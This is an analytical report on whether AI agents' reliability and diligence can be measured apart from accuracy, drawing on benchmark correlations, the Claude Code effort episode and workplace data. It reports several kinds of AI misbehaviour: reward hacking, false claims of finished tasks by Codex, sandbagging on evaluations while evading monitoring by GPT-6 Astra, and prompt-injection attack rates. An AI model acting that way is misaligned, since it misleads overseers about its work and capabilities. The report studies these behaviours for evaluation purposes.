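People who consider a separate measure redundant point out that a system that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but reply that this matters only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. At lower accuracy, models with the same score can differ in consistency, like the two imaginary agents that each score 60%, but that example doesn't show that real models differ this way. Rabanser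 and colleagues also define their four dimensions to be "independent of raw capability", but measures with separate definitions can still rise and fall together, as people's height and weight do.

Psychologists use the term "discriminant validity" for evidence that two tests measure different things. Tests of conscientiousness and intelligence have it, since the correlation between the two traits in people is about zero. If reliability is also separate from capability, models with equal accuracy should differ in reliability, the differences should persist on new tasks, and developers should be able to change either property without changing the other. If reliability is a by-product of capability, a model's accuracy should be enough to predict its reliability, whatever its training or settings.

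### Correlations among 15 models

The correlations below are this report's own calculations from the scores of 15 models on Princeton HAL's reliability tracker. Each score is an average over the two benchmarks in the Princeton study.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Calibration alone | 0.91 |
| Discrimination alone | 0.53 |
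| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Consistency of outcomes alone | 0.43 |
| Consistency of resource use alone | 0.41 |
| Consistency in the order of actions alone | 0.26 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions alone | 0.16 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |
| Robustness to rewording alone | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability is weaker evidence for the by-product view than it seems. It means that accuracy accounts for about 85% of the variation in overall reliability, but overall reliability is the average of predictability, consistency and robustness, and predictability varies about three times as much between models as either of the others. Predictability therefore largely determines which models score highest. The average of consistency and robustness alone has a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy.

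Predictability correlates so closely with accuracy partly because its formula is a version of the Brier score. If an agent is nearly always very confident, this formula gives it a score close to its accuracy. Discrimination has no such built-in link to accuracy and correlates with it much less.

The formula for consistency of outcomes, (2p − 1)², also depends on success rates. If an agent has the same chance p of solving every task, it scores 0 when p is 50%, 0.36 when p is 80% and 0.81 when p is 95%. If p varies between tasks, the agent's average score can be higher than (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy, but never lower. This minimum is high for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

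The tracker's scores fit this pattern. The four most accurate models score between 0.81 and 0.87 for consistency of outcomes, and the least accurate, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80. The other ten score between 0.55 and 0.73. The correlation of 0.43 understates how much consistency depends on accuracy, because an ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits. The correlation between consistency of outcomes and the minimum, (2a − 1)², is 0.80.

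The by-product view is therefore stronger for this metric than the table suggests, but it doesn't explain all the differences between models. At accuracies near 50%, the formula allows almost any score for consistency of outcomes. Three models with accuracies of 49.9%, 50.3% and 52.8% score 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73 for consistency, a difference that someone choosing among them by accuracy alone would miss.

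Robustness is harder to explain as a by-product of capability. It correlates only weakly with accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's questions. However, most models score close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and format changes, which leaves little variation for accuracy or question difficulty to explain.

Fifteen models are also too few for precise estimates. Even if the models were unrelated to each other, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.54 would run from 0.04 to 0.82. The real uncertainty is greater because the models come from only three companies, and models from the same company often share data and training methods. Leaving out just the least accurate model raises the correlation for consistency of outcomes from 0.43 to 0.66.

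The models were released over more than two years, which probably strengthens the correlations. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so two qualities can rise together even if developers improved them by different means. Among the six most accurate models, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is only 0.34. Six models are too few to prove much, and correlations tend to shrink when the range of accuracy is narrow. But companies usually choose between leading models, where accuracy may be a poor guide to reliability.

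A better test would compare many models released within a few months of each other. It would measure accuracy on one set of tasks and consistency on another, so that a few lucky runs could not raise both scores.

Larger models may also fail in less repeatable ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, a tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, a tendency to give different answers:

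error = bias² + variance

It defines "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance. In a simulated setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. Larger models can still be more consistent overall. If a model's error falls from 20 to 4 while the share from variance rises from 50% to 75%, the variance itself falls from 10 to 3. The larger model gives steadier answers, but its remaining mistakes are harder to anticipate.

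### One general ability?

Researchers have used factor analysis, a statistical method psychologists developed for intelligence tests, to look for the abilities behind benchmark scores. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single underlying quantity, or factor, can account for much of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

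Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, who found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell's comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, as abilities with a common source would. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreements mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that are too narrow. More detailed analyses find more dimensions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides broad abilities such as reasoning into several distinct skills, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four dimensions.

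A strong general factor is not evidence that reliability is part of capability. Factor analysis can only find patterns in the scores researchers give it, and these studies used success rates on capability benchmarks. Intelligence tests also produce a strong general factor, but they can't show that people differ in conscientiousness, however many tests are used. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates what each task demands and estimates one model's abilities at a time, so its results don't depend on which other models are in the sample, but it also covers only capabilities. To find out whether reliability is separate, researchers would have to include measures such as pass^k and the share of requested files an agent opens.

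One result suggests that benchmark scores reflect something besides general ability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a related method, principal component analysis. The first component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores, captured about half the variation in those scores and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second gave positive weight to agent tasks such as office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

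This second component could reflect diligence, since agents need follow-through to finish long tasks. But diligence is unlikely to make a model worse at interpreting videos or solving mathematics problems. The component also separates Anthropic's models from other companies' models, and Epoch AI gives the simplest explanation, which is that Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 opened every file in fewer than half of its runs, so strength at agentic work does not guarantee thoroughness.

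The finding is also statistically weak, since Epoch AI describes the second component as borderline significant and had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the best, so the data are closer to maximum than to typical performance. But the pattern persisted in Epoch AI's May update, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest, although their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

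Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores and the correlations between accuracy and reliability would look much the same in either world. But in the contingent world, reliability could stop improving if developers stopped working on it, even while accuracy kept rising.

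Release dates complicate these studies too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, with 0.68 for pairs in different subjects and 0.79 for pairs in the same subject. It warns that correlations will be higher when the benchmarks cover models from many years, because a much newer model will beat an old one on almost anything.

### Giving models a personality test

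Psychologists measure conscientiousness with questionnaires that ask people about themselves. The same questionnaires are easy to give to language models, but the models' answers are a poor guide to their behavior.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models a standard Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. They repeated each question 27 times under different instructions and temperatures. Among models trained as assistants, those that rated themselves as more conscientious also tended to rate themselves higher on self-regulation, as people do.

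Han and colleagues then tested 12 of these assistant models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

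Only about 24% of the relations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on humans predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance. For every trait, including conscientiousness, the share of relations in the expected direction did not differ significantly from 50%.

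Telling the models what personality to have changed their self-descriptions more reliably than their behaviour. When Han and colleagues instructed them to be agreeable, they described themselves as much more agreeable but were not consistently more likely to adopt the user's opinion. When instructed to show self-regulation, they reported far more conscientiousness, but their risk-taking did not reliably change. A developer therefore cannot check an agent's diligence by asking it whether it finishes what it starts, or assume that an instruction to be conscientious has worked because the agent says it is conscientious.

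These results do not show that models lack stable habits, because none of the tasks required a model to finish a long job. Han and colleagues also left out models that reason before answering, the kind most current agents use. Direct tests of behaviour give more evidence of stable habits. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across different toy-block tasks.

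### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had started cutting corners. Anthropic later traced the problem to changes in the product, so the episode comes close to an experiment on whether diligence can change while a model stays the same.

Nolan reports that in April Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives detailed figures for 6,852 sessions, apparently the same ones. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

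Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the reported problems to three changes. The table also includes an earlier change that Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, described in reply to the audit.

| Date | Change | Date reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | With the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the model began deciding for itself how long to reason | Not reversed, but users could switch it off |
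| 4 March | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 10 April |
| 16 April | New instructions limited the length of the model's messages | 20 April |

Anthropic's three changes cannot explain most of the decline in the audit. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The February drop coincided with both a new model and a new way of reasoning, so it may reflect a difference between models. Only the smaller decline in March fits the lower effort setting. The audit's data end on 1 April, before Anthropic restored the previous setting, so they cannot show whether the agent went back to reading more.

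The audit has other weaknesses. It covers one heavy user's projects, and that user moved from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to ten or more in March, so the work may have changed too. The early period contains only about 1,200 edits, and the later one about 15,000. Claude itself wrote the analysis, and some of its totals don't add up.

Its most striking figure comes from a script the user wrote to prevent Claude Code from stopping when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". The script intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is also the least reliable figure, because the user created the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so it could not have counted earlier cases fairly. The ratio of reading to editing does not have this problem.

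Anthropic's account of its own tests is better evidence that diligence needs a separate measure. The company says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Several weeks of testing found no harm from the instructions to write less. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but Anthropic's original tests clearly missed something that mattered to users. This was partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line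 sessions, even when Anthropic tested the public version.

The three changes did not affect developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API. Willison (2026) concludes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, that the models did not cause the reported problems. If so, a company can change how thoroughly an agent works without changing the underlying model.

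The episode shows that a model's diligence does not follow from what it can do at its best. It does not completely separate diligence from capability, though, because less reasoning can also make a model worse at hard problems. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave much faster answers but slightly lower intelligence, so users may have received work that was both less diligent and less capable.

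Not every error came from the effort setting either. After reading five transcripts from a user who had chosen high effort, bcherny reported that the model did no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user are a small and selected sample, but they suggest that a model can vary its effort within a single session.

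### Why an agent may do too little

Researchers and developers suggest several causes of low effort. Some arise in training and others from product settings, which are much easier to change.

Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that part of the problem comes from the people who grade a model's answers during training. They tend to prefer longer answers, which look more thorough, so models learn to write long ones. This would explain a padded report better than a skipped file. But long answers are expensive, so developers then push models to be brief, and Singhal thinks too much of this pressure makes them do less than users asked.

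Anthropic's instructions to write less are the best evidence for this second effect, because the company tested the same models with and without them. The instructions limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. They did not limit how many files the models read or how many tests they ran, yet the quality of the models' code fell, possibly because the models had been using some of that text to work through the problem.

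Computing costs give developers another reason to limit a model's effort. Bengio told Nolan that companies train models to solve problems without using too much computing power. Anthropic says it lowered the default effort to reduce long delays, and that the change also helped customers stay within their usage limits. Some users suspected the company of rationing computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but says it never intentionally degrades its models.

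Less reasoning may not save money if the agent has to redo its work. The user in the audit sent about as many prompts in March as in February, but Claude Code made 80 times as many requests to Anthropic's models. Much of the increase came from running more agents at once, and the February records may be incomplete, so the data don't show how much the extra mistakes cost.

Reward hacking, Bengio's main explanation, would be harder to fix. Suppose a training system rewards an agent for a convincing report and never checks which files it opened. The agent then gets the same reward for reading 11 files as for reading 80, with less work, so training will favour the shortcut. OpenAI has acknowledged a related fault in its Codex agent, which sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks.

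A developer could help distinguish these causes by giving an agent the same file review at several effort settings, with and without instructions to be brief. If it opens every file at high effort, the product settings are probably responsible. If it still skips files and claims to have read them, training is more likely the cause, and the developer may need to reward the model differently.

### How far the comparison with people goes

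Conscientiousness is a useful comparison for reliability because equally intelligent people may differ in how carefully they work, just as models with similar accuracy may differ in how consistently they succeed.

The statistics for people and AI models are harder to compare. The near-zero correlation between conscientiousness and intelligence in people comes from more than 160,000 individuals, with each trait measured by a separate test. The correlation of 0.54 between accuracy and consistency in AI comes from only 15 related models, and both properties were measured on the same tasks. No comparable study has measured how diligence relates to capability across many models.

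The analogy with human conscientiousness fails most clearly because an agent's diligence belongs to a combination of model, scaffold and settings. Wajo's scaffold made the model inside it follow through more often, and Anthropic changed the default effort for Claude Code's users in a single update. A person's conscientiousness usually changes slowly and carries over from one job to the next, so an employer can reasonably rely on a careful worker's record from last year. But a score for an agent's diligence applies only to the version and settings tested.

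## Do reliability measures explain results in real work better than accuracy alone?

Reliability measures might explain results in real work better than accuracy alone, but none of the studies and company reports discussed here has tested this. In data from real work, AI agents succeed less often than benchmark results suggest. It is unclear how much of this shortfall comes from unreliability, because agents also fail when they lack information, receive vague goals or make poor judgements.

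### The missing study

The test would follow the research on intelligence and conscientiousness in human workers. Researchers would predict agents' results at work from benchmark accuracy, then add a reliability score such as pass^k and check how much the prediction improved. The results would have to come from the job itself, such as the share of an agent's refunds that staff later had to correct.

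More accurate agents tend to be more consistent, so a simple correlation between consistency and good results would prove little. On Princeton HAL's tracker, consistency correlates with accuracy at 0.54. If accuracy correlated with results at work at 0.50, consistency would correlate with those results at 0.27 through accuracy alone. If the actual correlation between consistency and results were 0.40, adding consistency to accuracy would raise the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.50 to only 0.52. Researchers would need about 240 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, and the tracker covers 15 models.

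Employers' decisions would also complicate the comparison. A company that knows an agent is erratic may give it easier work or check it more often, so the agent's results may look no worse than a dependable one's. A good study would assign agents to jobs at random, or at least record how much checking each one received.

### OpenAI's data on delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) provides some of the most detailed workplace data, tracking the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. The table shows the share of these tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

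| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | 1 August to 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Watching training runs for problems | | | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | | | 25% |

A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR times people wherever it can. The November comparison used an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

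Leaving out uncertain outcomes can substantially change the measured success rate. For example, if the classifier couldn't judge a fifth of the tasks and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The success rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose they delegated only the two kinds of work in the table's last rows, and the agents never improved. If the share of monitoring rose from 9% to 39%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46%. OpenAI found that researchers' use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level tasks, which probably lowered the success rate. OpenAI warns that better agents may not be the only reason the success rate rose. Still, changes in delegation are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because METR's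 tests, where users don't choose the tasks, also show rapid progress this year.

People have little reason to delegate a task they expect an agent to get wrong. The 46% therefore applies to the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and the rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

In another way, the figures understate how useful the agents are. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A task finished after one correction is not an unaided success, but it may still save a researcher most of a day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to leading agents. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff. The question was hypothetical,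 and people who build agents may overrate them. Still, the answer suggests that experts can get a lot of value from an agent that fails at more than half of its longer tasks, if they supervise it.

All of these rates are averages, so none of them measures reliability, or how consistent the agents are at either kind of work. The gap between 79% and 25% would still help a manager decide what to delegate.

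### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam compares 80% time horizons from benchmarks with those for the companies' own work. Benchmark results imply a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon for work inside Google, which would be about 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

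The October success rates support internal horizons of roughly this size. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), METR's formula gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is a long extrapolation, and changing the success rate for the longer tasks by two percentage points in either direction would put it between 10 and 24 minutes, which is still far less than a working day.

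The same calculation gives weak evidence that unreliability does not cause the gap. It puts the 80% horizon at about an eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. If agents made many more careless mistakes in real work than on benchmarks, they would fail more of the short, easy tasks, and the fraction would be unusually small. Instead, the whole curve seems to have shifted, so that a two-hour job at OpenAI is as hard for an agent as a much longer one in METR's collection. An accuracy score from realistic tasks would capture that difference without a separate measure of reliability. However, two success rates are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

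Naam addresses three objections in an addendum. One concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Naam converts this score into time horizons, which grow exponentially, so a small error in the score can become a large error in hours.

METR's direct measurements are uncertain too. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates of the model's horizon, which depend on how METR scored attempts it had flagged for the model's behaviour. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust.

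The benchmark side of Naam's ratios could therefore be wrong by a large factor, but there is a gap with or without the index. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour when METR measured it, about five times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI's agents in September.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead cannot explain why OpenAI's models do worse at OpenAI than on benchmarks, so it does not undermine the matched ratios of 33 and 41. The objection is more serious for the ratios of 133 and 177, because the leading models may include Anthropic's. It is also more serious for any conclusion about agents in general.

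There is some evidence of such a lead. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Naam criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

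Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, doubts in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic could have such different experiences. The commenter argues that OpenAI's latest model is not far behind Anthropic's, so a large benefit at one company should also appear at the other. This is reasonable, although a small advantage at each step can become a large one over a long task.

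The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because a necessary file doesn't exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but workplaces will always have some. If 20% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, reducing the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. If 40% were impossible, the gap would still be nearly fourfold, and 40% seems high for work that experienced researchers chose to delegate. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

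Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted. The published success rates seem to support this. On the same assumptions as before, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours and 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. That would suggest agents' capability improved much faster than their dependability.

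But this result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have started at about 6 minutes and nearly tripled. Progress will also look slower than it is if researchers delegate harder tasks as their agents improve. Naam is probably right that benchmark-based horizons greatly overstate how long a task these companies can safely leave to an agent, but the exact ratios and the trend are much less certain.

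### Does unreliability slow AI's economic effects?

In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that poor reliability could be one reason AI agents haven't had rapid effects on the labour market, though they say it is not the only one. They think reliability will remain a separate concern in unsupervised, high-stakes work until agents are 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. OpenAI's 79% in monitoring, its stronger area, is far below that range.

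Unreliability could slow adoption, because staff who can't tell which of an agent's answers are wrong may spend much of the time it saved them checking all its work. Mistakes can also spread before anyone finds them. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day.

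Companies have adopted AI widely despite such errors. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts business adoption at 88% and the failure rate of agents on structured benchmarks at roughly one in three. VentureBeat presents the failure rate as evidence of a gap between capability and reliability, but it could also mean that a third of the tasks were too hard. The adoption figure doesn't show how much work companies have handed over to AI.

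Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Imperfect reliability has not stopped people from trying agents on long tasks, but these usage data don't show whether the work was any good. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells Codex.

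An agent may fail because it lacks context, such as how a company's systems work or what its staff have already tried, and access to that information can help. OpenAI reports that its agents are good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Researchers there now post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but it suggests that agents can handle company-specific problems when they can inspect the company's systems.

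Vague goals are a different obstacle. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. An agent's mistakes are also easier to catch when answers can be checked automatically. If companies get the most from agents in programming, this could be because agents are more capable there or because their work is easier to check, and data on where companies use agents can't easily separate these explanations.

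Poor judgement can hold back even a consistent agent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in tests by Kinniment and colleagues. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement in interviews. An agent that chose the same unpromising experiment every time would be consistent but would still waste the company's computing power.

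Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers, also emphasises a limit that would remain even if agents never made mistakes. He points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. People still do the work between the tasks they can specify well enough to delegate. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would increase the rate of releases by only 43%.

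Research inside AI companies may have similar limits. Grendel1209 notes that in OpenAI's November data, researchers' use of coding tools rose by about 900% from July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. OpenAI's September report names computing power as one constraint on research, so more reliable agents might not have led to many more experiments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some parts of it with people still involved. Either unreliable agents or a bottleneck elsewhere could explain that result.

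OpenAI could separate some of these causes by rerunning a sample of its agents' failed tasks from the same starting point. If an agent often succeeded on the second or third attempt, inconsistency would be an important cause of the failures. If it succeeded only after someone supplied a missing document or a clearer goal, the instructions would be the problem. If it still failed, that would suggest a lack of skill or judgement. To find out whether more reliable agents would raise output, a company would have to give them to only some teams and compare how many projects each team finished.

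## Which decisions need the best case, the average or the worst case?

The right measure depends on what happens to an agent's failures. If someone can easily recognise and discard them, the agent's best attempt matters most. If each failure takes a few minutes to repair, the average is a good guide. If nobody catches failures before they do harm, the user needs to know how often they happen and how bad they can get.

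### When one success is enough

A mathematician who wants a proof needs only one that is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof is correct however many of their attempts failed, so the relevant measure for this kind of work is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

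With enough attempts, even a very low success rate can be useful. Suppose 10,000 agents work separately on a problem and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving it (a pass@1 of 0.1%). The chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. The user still pays for the failures, so at $5 an attempt, each success would cost $5,000 on average.

This works only if the check is very accurate. If a reviewer wrongly accepted 1% of the bad proofs in this example, accepted bad proofs would outnumber good ones by about ten to one. A program that checks every logical step avoids that problem, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to prove.

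Consistency can be a drawback here. Of the two imaginary agents that average 60%, the inconsistent one is the better choice because only it benefits from retries. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers can trade consistency for variety by raising the temperature.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Someone who wants to misuse a model can also keep trying, so tests for dangerous capabilities should look for the most a model can do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, applies this principle to cybersecurity. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level, because with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This describes Astra at its best, and a low average success rate would not make it safe.

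A low score in such a test is reassuring only if the model did its best. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Retries also matter when harm requires several steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm needs a chain of successes, which lets the company place safeguards along the way. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps. It will complete all ten in a single pass about 0.1% of the time. But if its user can see which step failed and gets three tries at each, the chance rises to 26%. A model that is too unreliable to finish a harmful task alone may still be dangerous when a patient person uses it.

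Safeguards have to work every time, so they should be judged by the worst case. When OpenAI tests whether attackers can talk a model into giving harmful help, the model passes only if it resists all n attempts. The security company Gray Swan used a similar measure to test whether instructions hidden in outside content could make an agent do something harmful. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

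The attacker's pass@15 and the defender's pass^15 always add up to 100%, so Astra's pass^15 was 91.5%. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable, a single attack on Astra would succeed only about 0.6% of the time. Publishing only the 0.6% figure would make the defence look much stronger than it is against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### Work that nobody checks

Suppose a shop gives an agent 100 refund requests. The agent costs $1 per request and handles 95 of them correctly. A program checks each refund for 10 cents before any money moves, and an employee redoes the five wrong ones for $10 each. The shop pays $160 in total: $100 for the agent, $10 for the checks and $50 for the repairs.

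Without a check, each wrong refund costs the shop $400 in lost money and complaints. The total cost rises to $2,100, of which $2,000 comes from failures.

The table compares this standard agent with two others. The cautious agent handles only 90% of requests correctly but passes the rest to an employee instead of guessing. The premium agent handles 99% correctly but costs $5 per request and doesn't notice its mistakes.

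| | Standard agent | Cautious agent | Premium agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| Price per request | $1 | $1 | $5 |
| Result of the other requests | Wrong refund | Employee takes over | Wrong refund |
| Total cost with checks | $160 | $210 | $520 |
| Total cost without checks | $2,100 | $200 | $900 |

The standard agent is the cheapest with checks and the most expensive without them. Without checks, the cautious agent is the cheapest, despite having the lowest success rate. A shop that chose by accuracy would buy the premium agent in both cases and overpay.

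Different costs would change the answer. If a wrong refund cost less than $20, the standard agent would be cheaper than the cautious one even without checks. If each check cost more than 50 cents, the shop would do better using the cautious agent without checks.

The average can also hide a rare disaster, as it can in the Princeton safety score. Suppose 1 in 20 of the standard agent's mistakes costs $8,000 and the rest are harmless. The average loss is still $2,000 per 100 requests, but a trial of 100 requests would have a 78% chance of revealing no costly mistake. The shop would need about 1,200 requests without a costly mistake to be 95% confident that such mistakes happen less than once in 400 requests. A short trial may therefore not show whether an agent is safe to leave unattended.

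Pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts, matters when an unattended agent repeats the same job. An agent with a 99% chance of running a weekly payroll correctly has only a 59% chance of getting through a year without an error. When requests vary, the average success rate is enough to predict the number of failures.

### How much reliability to require

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety, and keep an agent in an isolated trial until it meets them. They compare this to certifying an aircraft before it enters service. They would also vary the requirements by job. A customer service agent might need minimum scores for consistency and predictability, while a coding agent might face stricter rules about destructive operations.

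Rabanser and colleagues don't propose specific numbers, and a single number for every job would be hard to justify. In the refund example, a 95% success rate was good enough with a 10-cent check but very expensive without one. They also warn that a good score isn't sufficient reason to deploy an agent. They want companies to keep monitoring it, report incidents and investigate what went wrong, as safety-critical industries do.

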